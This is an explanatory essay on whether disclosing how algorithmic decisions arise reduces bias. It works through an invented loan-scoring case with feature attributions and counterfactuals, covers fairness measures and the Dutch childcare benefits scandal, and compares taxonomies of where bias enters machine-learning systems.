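# Transparency about how outputs arise as a remedy for bias in algorithmic decision-making

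## What a biased decision is, and what can be disclosed about it

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of computer programs to make decisions about people, or to advise the officials who make them. Banks use them to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, courts to estimate who will reoffend, and welfare agencies to select claims for investigation. Some of these systems treat groups of people unfairly. A common proposal is to be transparent about how the outputs arise, so that people can see the unfairness and correct it. The idea goes back to the automated credit scoring of the 1970s. Whether transparency makes outcomes fairer is a separate question from whether institutions owe people an explanation of decisions for its own sake.

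Transparency covers two practices that are easy to confuse, though an institution can do either without the other. Process disclosure means explaining how a system produces its outputs, by describing its rules, inputs, weights, or design choices, or by giving the reasons for one decision. Outcome disclosure means publishing a system's decisions, broken down by group, without explaining how it makes them.

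### A refused loan

Take an invented case. Dana asks a bank for £8,000. She earns £30,000 a year, has missed no payments in the past two years, and lives in a postcode where 12% of the bank's earlier borrowers defaulted. The bank's scoring model combines these three facts as follows:

score = 300 + 4 × (income in thousands of pounds) − 30 × (missed payments) − 10 × (postcode default rate in per cent)

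Dana's score is 300 + 120 − 0 − 120 = 300. The bank lends to anyone who scores 360 or more, so it refuses her.

A computer set the model's weights of 4, 30 and 10; nobody at the bank picked them. The developers gave it the records of several thousand past borrowers, which showed what the bank knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid. The computer started from arbitrary weights, compared the resulting scores with what had happened, and adjusted the weights little by little until borrowers who repaid mostly scored higher than those who defaulted. The bank then applies the finished formula to people without knowing whether they will repay.

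People still choose the model's inputs, the past records it learns from, what it predicts, and the cut-off. The score is only an estimate of how likely repayment is, and it becomes a decision when the bank settles how much risk it will take. With the same model and a cut-off of 300, Dana would have her loan.

Real systems are rarely this small. Many combine hundreds of decision trees, or pass the inputs through a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose weights are set together during training. A modern system's internal state can include millions of interacting variables (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*).

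Different people might want to know different things about the refusal. Dana would like to know why she was refused and how to get a different answer next time. In many countries the law requires the bank to give her some reason. The loan officer, who may be able to overrule the score, could use a list of the facts that lowered it. A regulator could demand the formula, the training records and the approval rates of different groups. The public, including journalists and researchers, might get a general description of the model or a table of approval rates. The developer already has the formula but may never have checked how refusals are distributed across groups.

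*A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar list: developers, deployers such as the bank, regulators, users such as the loan officer, and affected parties such as Dana. It reviews 175 articles that credit explanations with some benefit to fairness, and finds many of the claims vague about which kind of explanation helps whom, and what sort of fairness it promotes. It also distinguishes observing unfairness from altering it. A regulator who learns that the bank refused Dana a loan because of her postcode has observed unfairness, but the outcome becomes fairer only if the bank changes the formula or the decision.

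### Two senses of bias, and how to measure unfairness

In statistics, bias is any systematic deviation from the truth. A model that predicts a 15% chance of default for borrowers who default 10% of the time is biased in this sense, but if it makes the same error for every group, it does not wrong any particular group. In the moral sense, bias is unfair treatment, which can result even from accurate predictions. If past discrimination has made one district poorer, its residents may well default more often, and a model that predicts this correctly will keep rejecting them. The debate over disclosure is about unfair treatment, so statistical bias matters to it mainly when the errors fall more on one group than on others.

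A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, for which the law or ethics forbids treating people unfavourably. A formula that took 20 points off every woman's score would use one openly. Dana's formula contains no protected attribute, but it can still be biased, because an input can be a proxy, meaning that it is correlated with a protected attribute without being one. If 70% of the applicants from Dana's postcode belong to an ethnic minority, against 10% of the bank's applicants overall, a penalty for living there falls mostly on that minority. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) explains that deleting race and sex from the data, an approach known as fairness through unawareness, does not work because the remaining variables carry much of the same information.

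The simplest measure of unfairness between groups is demographic parity, which *Fairness Testing* (2022) defines as an equal probability of a favourable outcome across demographic groups. Researchers often express it as a ratio. If the bank approves 60% of majority applicants and 42% of minority applicants, the ratio is 42 ÷ 60, or 0.7.

A ratio of 0.7 falls short of the best-known benchmark, the four-fifths rule. The rule comes from US employment law, though researchers apply it well beyond hiring. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces US law against discrimination at work. Under the EEOC (2024) guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact". A smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on very few people.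 An employer can still defend a procedure that has an adverse impact by showing that it is a valid test for the job.

The same guidelines include an early form of outcome disclosure. Employers must keep records of how their selection procedures affect each race, sex and ethnic group, and make those records available for inspection. The agencies will usually examine the separate parts of a hiring process only if the process as a whole shows adverse impact.

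It is unclear how long this will last. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that the guidelines violate the Constitution by pressing employers to discriminate by race to avoid liability for unequal results. The department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) wrote the opinion in response to a question from the EEOC. By July the EEOC was planning to rescind the guidelines, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. A separate proposal would end the duty to keep the records. The statute behind the guidelines is unchanged, and private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring claims over unequal results.

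The error-rate gap, unlike demographic parity, takes into account whether decisions are correct. It is the difference between groups in how often a system wrongly flags or wrongly clears people. If the bank refuses 10% of the majority applicants who would have repaid and 25% of the minority applicants who would have repaid, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of this kind set off the dispute over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. In lending, the gap is hard to measure because a bank never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and has to estimate it.

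The two measures can disagree even about a perfect model. If 90% of one group and 70% of another would repay, a bank that lends to exactly those people makes no errors, so its error-rate gap is zero. Its approval ratio, however, is 70 ÷ 90, or 0.78, which is below four-fifths. Publishing only approval rates would make this bank look worse than publishing only error rates, so even outcome disclosure requires choosing what to count.

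Both measures belong to group fairness, which compares groups as wholes. Individual fairness compares persons: people who are alike in the respects that matter should get similar treatment. The standard formulation comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They assume a measure of how far apart any two people are for the task at hand, on a scale from 0 to 1, and require that the system's treatment of two people never differ by more than the people do:

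D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are the two people, d is the distance between them, M(x) is the set of probabilities the system assigns to the possible outcomes for x, and D is the distance between two such sets. If two loan applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

Dwork and colleagues developed this rule because parity between groups can conceal gross unfairness to individuals. A bank could reach equal approval rates by lending to the minority applicants least likely to repay, then cite their defaults as a reason to stop. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) gives a less contrived example, a small hiring case in which the model selects a third of the men and a third of the women. Parity holds exactly, but some candidates fare worse than others who closely resemble them.

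The difficulty with individual fairness is choosing the distance d. Anyone who says Dana is like an applicant with the same income and payment record in a different postcode has already decided that the postcode should not count. Dwork and colleagues want the measure to be public and open to challenge, and they imagine a regulator or a civil rights organisation setting it. This would be an unusual form of process disclosure, because it would make public the standard of comparison rather than the formula. Even if the standard is agreed, treating similar people alike does not show that the treatment is justified, as *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) objects. A bank that refuses everybody in Dana's position is consistent, whether or not it has a good reason to refuse them.

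Individual fairness does not guarantee group fairness either. Dwork and colleagues proved that their rule ensures parity between two groups only when the groups are already close on the chosen measure. Where incomes differ sharply between groups and income counts towards that measure, treating like cases alike will reproduce the difference.

### What the bank could disclose

The main forms of disclosure differ a good deal in what they contain. Every row of the table except the last is process disclosure.

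| Form | What it contains | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and weights | The program, and the numbers it acquired in training | The scoring formula with its 4, 30 and 10, and the code that runs it |
| Design documents | A record of the choices behind the system: its purpose, data, inputs, tests and cut-off | A memo on why the bank uses postcode default rates and lends at 360 |
| Feature attribution | A number for each input: how much it moved this output | Minus 70 points for the postcode |
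| Counterfactual explanation | What would have had to differ for the decision to change | Approval at an income of £45,000 |
| Interpretable model | A model simple enough that a person can follow the whole calculation | A three-input sum that she can redo on paper |
| Stated reasoning | The text a language model writes on its way to an answer, also called its chain of thought | The paragraphs such a model would write if the bank had it assess her application |
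| Outcome disclosure | Decisions or errors by group, with no account of how they arise | Approval rates of 60% and 42% |

Code and weights share a row because code alone reveals little about a learned model. The same program, trained on another bank's records, would have different weights and refuse different people. The bank has to choose an interpretable model when it builds the system, before there is anything to disclose. Stated reasoning exists only for language models, the systems behind chatbots. They produce text one small piece at a time and can work through a case in words before giving a verdict.

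The figures in an outcome disclosure usually come from an outcome audit, which compares a system's decisions or errors across groups, or tests how its decisions change when only a protected attribute changes. An auditor might submit the same application to a bank twice, once as a man's and once as a woman's, and compare the results. Outsiders can sometimes do this without the bank's cooperation and without seeing its code.

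### How to compute a feature attribution

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes a family of attribution methods that start from a base value and add a number for each input, so that the total matches the model's output, at least approximately. SHAP, the method the paper proposes, starts from the average score the model would give if nothing were known about the applicant. For a linear formula like the bank's, if the inputs vary independently, each input's number is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value.

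Say the bank's average applicant earns £40,000, has missed one payment and lives in a postcode with a 5% default rate. The average score is then 300 + 160 − 30 − 50 = 380.

| Input | Weight | Dana | Average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£ thousands) | +4 | 30 | 40 | 4 × (30 − 40) = −40 |
| Missed payments | −30 | 0 | 1 | −30 × (0 − 1) = +30 |
| Postcode default rate (%) | −10 | 12 | 5 | −10 × (12 − 5) = −70 |

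The attributions add up to −80, and 380 − 80 gives Dana's 300. (The paper gives the formula's constant, 300, as the starting point for linear models, but that cannot be right for this calculation because 300 − 80 is 220.) Her clean payment record helped her, her income hurt her, and her address hurt her most.

For other models, the order in which the inputs are changed matters. Suppose a model takes off 40 points only when an applicant has both a low income and a bad postcode. If we start with an average applicant and substitute Dana's income, the score stays the same. If we then substitute her postcode, the score drops by 40, so the postcode seems responsible for the whole loss. In the opposite order, the income seems responsible. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, solves this by averaging each input's effect over every possible order, which here assigns 20 points to each input.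 With 30 inputs there are over a billion combinations, so in practice the software samples them or takes shortcuts.

Lundberg and Lee proved that this averaging is the only additive method that meets three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's output, and an absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's number must not fall. The proof gave people a strong reason to consider this the correct method.

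However, it holds only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves this consequential choice open. In the calculation above, an absent input took the average value among all the bank's applicants. Suppose the bank instead compares Dana with applicants from her own postcode, who on average earn £32,000 and have missed one payment, and who share the 12% default rate. Their average score is 278. Dana's attributions become −8 for income, +30 for payments and 0 for the postcode, which add up to +22 and again give her a score of 300. The postcode has gone from the largest penalty to no penalty, although the model and the applicant are the same and both calculations are correct.

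### How to produce a counterfactual explanation

Counterfactual explanations give a change that would have led to a different decision, without using weights or averages. Wachter and colleagues illustrate the idea with an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have received it on £45,000. The bank could send Dana the same explanation, because she is 60 points short and each extra £1,000 of income is worth 4 points, so she would have needed £15,000 more. Wachter and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation more generally as a statement that the system returned a score because certain variables had particular values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had had other values and everything else had stayed constant.

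When the model is too complicated to find a counterfactual by division, a program searches for one. It makes altered copies of the application, runs them through the model, keeps the ones that are approved and reports the one with the smallest change. Dana would also get her loan if she lived in a postcode with a default rate of 6%, or if she earned £40,000 and lived in one with a rate of 10%. Whether £15,000 of income is a bigger change than six percentage points of neighbourhood default depends on how the programmer scales the two. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving several different counterfactuals, chosen partly by what the person can change. A letter that mentioned only Dana's income would be true, but she couldn't tell from it that her address counted.

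The method is attractive because the bank does not have to reveal the formula. Wachter and colleagues intend it to help the person affected understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result. They argue that she can do all three without understanding the system's internal logic.

Attributions and counterfactuals are both post-hoc explanations when a second method produces them after a complex model has produced a decision. Neither is strictly necessary for the bank's three-input formula, because Dana could work out every number above from the formula and the averages. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself". With a complex model, both Dana and the bank would depend on the second method's approximation.

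### Three sources of opacity

The sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine "Thinks"*, distinguished three reasons why someone like Dana cannot see how the bank reached its decision.

One obstacle to disclosure is deliberate secrecy, when a company or government agency knows how its system works but doesn't reveal it. Wachter and colleagues list the usual motives as protecting trade secrets and the privacy of other people in the data, and stopping applicants from gaming the system. If Dana knew that only the last two years of payments counted, she could time her application accordingly.

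Another obstacle is lack of expertise. Reading code and statistical models is a specialist skill, so a bank could publish all of its own and most applicants would still not understand how it made its decisions. The same publication might be very useful to a regulator with engineers on staff, or to a newspaper that can hire one.

The last is the complexity of the model itself. In a large learned model, thousands of inputs may interact, and the intermediate quantities need not correspond to anything a person would recognise as a reason. Burrell argues that even specialists who built the system and have full access to it cannot follow how it reaches a decision. Dana's bank does not have this problem yet. If it replaced its formula with a thousand decision trees, a court could order it to publish them and an expert could read any one of them, but nobody could follow all thousand at once to see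 why she was refused.

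## The ethical concerns about biased automated decisions

A single Dutch case raises most of the ethical objections to biased automated decisions. During the 2010s, the country's tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used a scoring model to pick out some of them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare, up to 96% for families on low incomes. It pays in advance, works out the exact entitlement later and reclaims any excess. From 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, used a "risk classification model" to decide which applications its staff should check. The most detailed account of the model is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, an investigation report that the Dutch data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published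 in July 2020. Training the model on past examples of correct and incorrect applications produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery. Every month the software scored all the applications, and caseworkers manually checked the 100 with the highest scores.

One indicator in the model was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. On the scorecard for May 2018, one answer was worth 8 points and the other −1, and the head of the benefits office told the regulator that not being Dutch raised the risk. Citizenship alone could not produce a high score. Documents confirm that the indicator was in use from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax office said it dated from 2013. By law, a foreigner's entitlement depends on lawful residence, but the model had no indicator for that.

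The risk model treated a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch, although press coverage often described the victims as people with two nationalities. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), for example, reported that the tax office still had 1.4 million people on record as dual nationals in 2018, and that this affected their chances of an allowance. The tax office did keep those records unlawfully, and staff looked some of them up when searching for organised fraud.

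Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how a high score suspended the families' payments. A caseworker who then found an error, however small, could label the parent a fraudster. The office could reclaim everything it had paid, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. Poorer families had received more and therefore owed more. If a parent labelled a fraudster owed over €3,000, the office assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let her repay in instalments. Families lost homes and jobs, and some marriages broke up. The office had a motive to continue, because it had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection. Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only a small part of this. Harsh rules, and officials who applied them rigidly, caused much of the harm.

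Hardly anyone could see how decisions were made. Caseworkers who received the applications could not tell which indicators had raised the score. Parents who asked what was wrong with their paperwork often got no answer. Eychenne, in *In the Netherlands, a Discriminatory Algorithm has Impoverished Thousands of Families*, describes a couple who sent proof of payment in 2014 and got only further demands for unspecified documents, followed by claims for €7,000, €9,000 and €5,000. Journalists, politicians and oversight bodies could not get meaningful information about the model. When the regulator asked in 2017, the tax administration replied that it held no data on dual nationality and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The head of the benefits office corrected this in April 2019.

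Amnesty International calls the model a black box, and it was one for the caseworkers. The regulator was hindered more by secrecy than by complexity. Once its inspectors had the scorecards, they could read them and find the line for nationality.

The regulator concluded that the tax office had broken the law by keeping second nationalities on file and by using nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud. It found both uses discriminatory because the difference in treatment was disproportionate to the aim. Amnesty International goes further and calls the model racial profiling. The regulator fined the tax office €2.75 million in 2021 and a record €3.7 million the following year over a separate fraud blacklist of 270,000 people (Associated Press, 2022). A parliamentary committee had already concluded in December 2020 that the families had suffered an unprecedented injustice,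 and the cabinet resigned a month later.

### What is wrong with such decisions

The simplest complaint is that these systems make life worse for people who already have less. A poor family may lose its home over a demand for €10,000, while a rich one loses only some savings. The harm can also reinforce itself, even if nobody makes a mistake or bears a grudge. *The Ethics of Algorithms* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021), a review of research in the field, gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. Defendants whose friends have criminal records get a higher risk score and are more likely to go to prison. More people in the same circle then have a convicted friend.

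People also object to being judged by statistics about a group, arguing that each of us should answer for our own conduct. According to Amnesty International, the tax office once received a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality and, in response, investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. For about 98% of them, the only ground for suspicion was the alleged conduct of other people.

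Every prediction about a person generalises from other people. Dana's clean payment record counts in her favour only because past borrowers with clean records mostly repaid, and a loan officer who relies on experience reasons in the same way. The objection to judging people by group statistics is more convincing when limited to cases where the facts about the individual are easy to check. The tax office, for example, could have looked at each family's paperwork before it stopped the money.

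Another objection is that biased decisions are disrespectful. An employer who rejects a qualified applicant because of her race wrongs her even if race correlates with something the employer wants, as Creel and Hellman (2022) point out in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. This may be because the decision treats her as a lesser member of society. Amnesty International makes a similar objection to the tax office, arguing that its use of nationality reveals a belief that foreigners are more prone to fraud, and noting that officials called some Caribbean families an "Antillean nest". The objection is harder to prove against a learned model, since its points were set in training and nobody needed to hold the belief. Still, somebody chose to include citizenship among the inputs. A table of approval rates could not settle whether a decision was disrespectful, because the disrespect lies in the grounds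 for the decision.

Another concern is that people lose any chance to contest the decision. Any system that handles thousands of cases will get some wrong, and the person affected often has the facts that would correct the error. Creel and Hellman imagine a lender that tells Jane Doe it refused her because of an earlier bankruptcy. If she has never been bankrupt, she can say so. The Dutch parents could not do this because nobody told them which fact was in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes complaints that compare how people fare from complaints that do not. This complaint needs no comparison, because an office that withheld this information from every family would wrong each of them even though it treated them all alike.

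### One error, many decision-makers

Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with a wrong that arises only when many institutions make the same mistake about the same person. They reject the common view that an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. After considering several meanings of "arbitrary", such as unpredictable or bound by no rule, they define an arbitrary way of selecting people as one that serves the decision-maker's own aims less well than it could. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is being arbitrary. But a rejected candidate who complained about this would be claiming that the employer owes her a duty to pursue his own interests efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think he does. They allow exceptions, for instance where the employer has promised to use certain criteria, or in criminal justice, where the stakes create a duty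 to be accurate.

An arbitrary hiring rule does more harm when many employers use it. A candidate rejected because of one manager's quirk can apply elsewhere, but if every firm uses the same software, she will face the same quirk each time she applies. By 2021, more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same screening tool, HireVue. Competing tools can also share a quirk if their developers trained them on the same data. For example, if the few Williams College graduates in a common dataset all happened to be terrible employees, several models might learn to reject anyone who went there. Being shut out of most jobs or loans seriously harms a person, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and even a rule that serves the employers may not be justified.

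This can happen in a system that passes every test of group fairness, because the people it excludes need not belong to any recognised group. It may exclude only one person, and an audit that compares groups would miss her.

Creel and Hellman propose choosing at random between equally accurate models for each decision, a remedy that also does not require explaining why a model fails. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model picks nine of the ten and misses Juan, while another picks nine and misses Alice. If every employer uses the first model, Juan never gets an interview. Choosing at random would let Juan and Alice each get through some of the time.

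Randomising suits markets where people can apply to many employers or lenders. It would do less for someone who depends on a single welfare office. If the Dutch tax office had chosen its model at random each month, it might have spread the false accusations over more families without reducing the number of accusations.

### Mittelstadt's map of the concerns

In 2016, Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues instead sorted the concerns by where in the process they arise. An algorithm turns data into evidence for a conclusion, the conclusion prompts an action, and someone may be held responsible for the result. Three of their six concerns are about the evidence, two are about the effects of acting on it, and the last, traceability, involves both. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* has since adopted the same categories for evidence. The right-hand column below applies all six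 concerns to the Dutch case.

| Concern | What it means | In the childcare benefits case |
|---|---|---|
| Inconclusive evidence | A correlation or a probability may not justify action against an individual | A high score meant only that an application resembled past incorrect ones, yet it stopped the payments |
| Inscrutable evidence | People cannot see how the data led to the conclusion | Caseworkers did not know which indicators had raised a score |
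| Misguided evidence | A conclusion can be no better than the data behind it | The model used citizenship, although the law looks to lawful residence |
| Unfair outcomes | The resulting actions treat some groups worse | Non-Dutch applicants got higher risk scores |
| Transformative effects | Algorithms reduce people's autonomy or their control over information about themselves | The tax office kept second nationalities on file without needing them |
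| Traceability | It is hard to find the cause of a harm and the person responsible | Designers chose the inputs, training set the points, and caseworkers applied the fraud label |

The map lists inscrutable evidence and unfair outcomes separately, and a system can have either problem without the other. How bias gets into a system comes up mainly under another entry, misguided evidence.

Tsamados and colleagues, who belong to the same research group, checked the map against later work. They searched for publications from November 2016 to March 2020, found 4,891 papers and selected 118 for full review. They kept all six categories and mainly added proposed solutions, such as standard datasheets recording where a dataset came from, or an outside body that holds data on protected attributes and uses it to look for discrimination. They also noted that the original map had left out the growing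 interest in using algorithms for socially beneficial ends.

The update includes a newer idea under traceability called "agency laundering", which means blaming an algorithm to distance oneself from something morally suspect. Its example is Facebook, which let reporters buy advertising aimed at a category of users called "Jew hater". The company replied that algorithms had created the category from what users typed into their profiles.

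Tsamados and colleagues follow earlier work in calling transparency a "pro-ethical condition", meaning that it can help or hinder other things that matter, such as fairness, but is not an ethical principle in its own right. They warn that treating transparency as an end in itself may leave existing problems unsolved and create new ones.

### Owing people an explanation, and using one to make decisions fairer

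Many people would say the tax office owed the parents an explanation even if it would have changed nothing. A state that takes a family's money and refuses to say why fails to treat them as citizens entitled to hold it to account. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on the grounds that people have an interest in being able to advocate for themselves.

Creel and Hellman doubt that job applicants are entitled to a selection rule they can understand. They trace the value of explanations to three practical uses: keeping out forbidden factors such as race, showing people what they could improve, and catching false data. If explanations have no other value, one that did none of these things would be worth nothing to the person who received it.

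The claim that explanations make decisions fairer is separate from the claim that they show respect to the people affected. The two are easy to confuse in a case like the Dutch one, where silence both insulted the parents and hid the discrimination. But an office can remove a source of discrimination without explaining its decisions. In October 2018 the tax office dropped citizenship from its model because, by its own account, the indicator no longer helped to predict incorrect applications. The regulator's inspectors did not visit until the following April, and the change brought parents no nearer to an explanation. An office could also tell every foreign applicant exactly how many points it had deducted for her nationality, and keep deducting them.

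People who propose disclosure as a remedy for bias are claiming that it makes decisions fairer. That claim needs evidence about how outcomes differ when institutions disclose more, but such evidence cannot settle whether people have a right to an explanation. Courts owe convicted defendants their reasons even if appeals hardly ever succeed, and institutions could likewise owe people explanations even if an experiment found that explanations changed no decisions. Good results would not establish a right either, since a practice can be useful without anyone being entitled to it.

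## Where bias enters a system, and which disclosures would reveal it

A disclosure can reveal a bias only if it covers the part of the system where the bias arises. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two invented projects. A medical researcher builds a model that detects heart attacks from hospital records, but it misses more of them in women. She adds the records of more women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague trains a model to rate applicants for laboratory jobs, using the ratings that people gave earlier candidates. It scores women lower than men. He adds more women too, but nothing changes, because both the old and the added ratings are unfair to women. Disclosing the number of women in the training data would have pointed only to the first problem.

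Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum drew up an early list of the sources of bias in computer systems in 1996, when few of the systems learned from data. They call a system biased if it discriminates against some people both systematically and unfairly, so a random glitch that denies one customer a loan does not count. They divide bias into three categories, ordered by when it arises. Pre-existing bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, as when people who think of computers as a boys' hobby write educational software that appeals mostly to boys. Technical bias comes from the limits of the technology, or from forcing a human matter into a form a computer can handle. For example, if an airline booking screen has room for only a few flights, the airlines listed first sell more tickets. Emergent bias appears after release, when the users or their circumstances differ from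 what the designers expected. For example, a mathematics game that rewards competition may put off pupils who grew up valuing cooperation.

Three later taxonomies deal with models that learn from data. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) goes through the steps of building a hiring model and examines how each could lead to discrimination, usually unintentionally. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised the argument for the EEOC. *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* (Danks and London, 2017) lists five sources of bias, and Suresh and Guttag list seven.

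### Bias in the records

Records that accurately describe an unfair world can still lead to bias, which Suresh and Guttag call historical bias. Their example is word embeddings, the lists of numbers that many language programs use to represent words. Computers learn these from large collections of text, and they tend to link "nurse" with women and "engineer" with men. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of the framework, used image search as its example. Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018, so a search for "CEO" that matched reality would show almost only men. Whether it should is a question about values that people cannot settle with better data.

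Other records leave people out, which Suresh and Guttag call representation bias. ImageNet is a collection of 1.2 million photographs that developers use to train image recognition. About 45% of them come from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Models trained on it are worse at recognising a bridegroom in a picture from India or Pakistan. Barocas and Selbst raise the same concern about hiring. If a firm has employed few older people, the computer may never learn to favour the backgrounds that the firm's successful older employees shared. Danks and London class cases like this as training data bias. Their example is a self-driving car that is trained only in Pittsburgh, learns the local driving habits and is then sold across the country.

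Even a perfectly representative sample may contain too few members of a small group. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, a model trained on a representative sample of that age group will have few examples of pregnancy to learn from.

The records may also be wrong about the people they do include. Barocas and Selbst describe an employer who has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges and historically black colleges. A model trained on those decisions will learn to reject these graduates too. Barocas (2019), in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, points out that the model would seem to perform well on the standard tests, because the tests treat the old decisions as correct.

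Suresh and Guttag call it measurement bias when the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the real one, or a poorer one for some groups than for others. Programs like COMPAS use arrests as a stand-in for crimes because nobody has a record of all crimes. Since the police watch minority neighbourhoods more closely, the same conduct leads to more arrests there. Inputs can have this fault too. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* notes that pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, are not equally accurate for all racial groups. A model that relies on their readings inherits the error.

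### Bias in the design

Before training starts, somebody has to decide what the model will predict. An employer may want "good" employees, but the prediction has to be of something countable, such as sales or years in the job. Reasonable people will disagree about the definition of "good", and Barocas and Selbst warn that each definition can affect protected groups differently, often in ways that nobody notices at the time.

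The developers then choose which facts about each person to use. Many employers rely heavily on the reputation of an applicant's university, though it may be a poor measure of her skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious universities less often, so employers overlook more of the capable people among them. More detailed information would help, but collecting it costs money, while the name of the university is free.

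An input can be a good predictor and still introduce bias. Evolv built a tool to predict which employees would soon leave, and one of the best predictors was the distance between home and work. Because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, distance can be a proxy for race, so Evolv dropped it. Other companies kept using it. Barocas and Selbst describe models of this kind as "too good", since they pick up real differences caused by past exclusion. An employer who wanted to discriminate could also choose such inputs deliberately to conceal that intent, which they call masking. They thought masking less pressing than accidental discrimination, because intent is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from an expensive way of hiding it.

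Danks and London use the term "algorithmic focus bias" both for using information that should be ignored and for ignoring information that would help. The points for citizenship on the Dutch tax office's scorecard are a clear example of the first. Developers sometimes cannot avoid both. When a protected attribute helps predict the outcome, using it may be illegal, but leaving it out makes the model less accurate. In a harder case that Danks and London describe, gender is correlated with a job-relevant trait that nobody could object to using but that is difficult to measure. They do not claim to know whether an employer may use gender as a proxy for that trait.

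Training can also make a model work less well for some groups than for others. Aggregation bias, in Suresh and Guttag's terms, arises when a single model is used for groups that differ in ways that matter. For example, a general program for analysing Twitter posts can misclassify a local rapper's lyrics as aggression when it is applied to posts by young people in Chicago gangs. Learning bias arises when a choice about how to train the model widens a gap in performance. Developers often shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, for example, and the smaller model loses more accuracy on rare cases than on common ones.

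Poor testing can then leave these biases undetected. Suresh and Guttag's example of evaluation bias is commercial face-analysis software, which did far worse on dark-skinned women than on other people. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test collections. Failing on a third of the dark-skinned women in the second collection would raise a program's overall error rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

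### Bias in use

A system can work well where its developers tested it and badly elsewhere. Danks and London call this transfer context bias. An American self-driving car would be dangerous in Britain, where people drive on the left. Less obviously, a program from a research hospital might recommend treatments that a rural clinic can't provide. Danks and London admit that this bias is not sharply distinct from training data bias. If the developers meant the car to be used worldwide, they trained it on the wrong data, but if they meant it only for America, whoever shipped it to Britain is at fault. Telling the two apart would require a record of the intended use.

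People can also misread a system's output, which Danks and London call interpretation bias. They imagine a monitoring system that gives each person a "surveillance value". The number could mean that the person's identity is uncertain, that he is probably doing something wrong now, or that he resembles known offenders. An operator who misinterprets the number will watch the wrong people, even if it is correct.

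Suresh and Guttag's term "deployment bias" covers many of the same problems. Courts have used scores that estimate the risk of reoffending to help decide how long sentences should be, although the scores were not designed for that. Judges also combine the score with their own judgement in ways that a test of the program alone cannot predict. Suresh and Guttag cite research on Kentucky's courts which showed that evaluating such tools in isolation had created unrealistic ideas of their benefits.

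### How the taxonomies compare

The four lists include many of the same problems, though they match only approximately. A dash means that the list has no obvious place for the problem.

| Where bias arises | Friedman and Nissenbaum | Barocas and Selbst | Danks and London | Suresh and Guttag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unfair world, recorded accurately | Pre-existing | Proxies | Training data | Historical |
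| Who is in the records | Pre-existing | Training samples | Training data | Representation |
| What the records say about them | Pre-existing | Training labels | Training data | Measurement |
| What the model predicts | Technical | Target definition | – | Measurement |
| Which inputs it uses | Pre-existing or technical | Feature choice, proxies | Focus | Measurement |
| How it learns | Technical | – | Processing | Aggregation, learning |
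| How developers test it | – | – | – | Evaluation |
| How people use it | Emergent | – | Transfer of context, interpretation | Deployment |
| Intent to discriminate | Pre-existing | Masking | – | – |

Suresh and Guttag object that the term "training data bias", which is also a category in a later taxonomy built on Danks and London's, groups together problems that need different solutions. The term would cover both of their example models, one for detecting heart attacks and one for hiring, though more data improved only the heart attack model.

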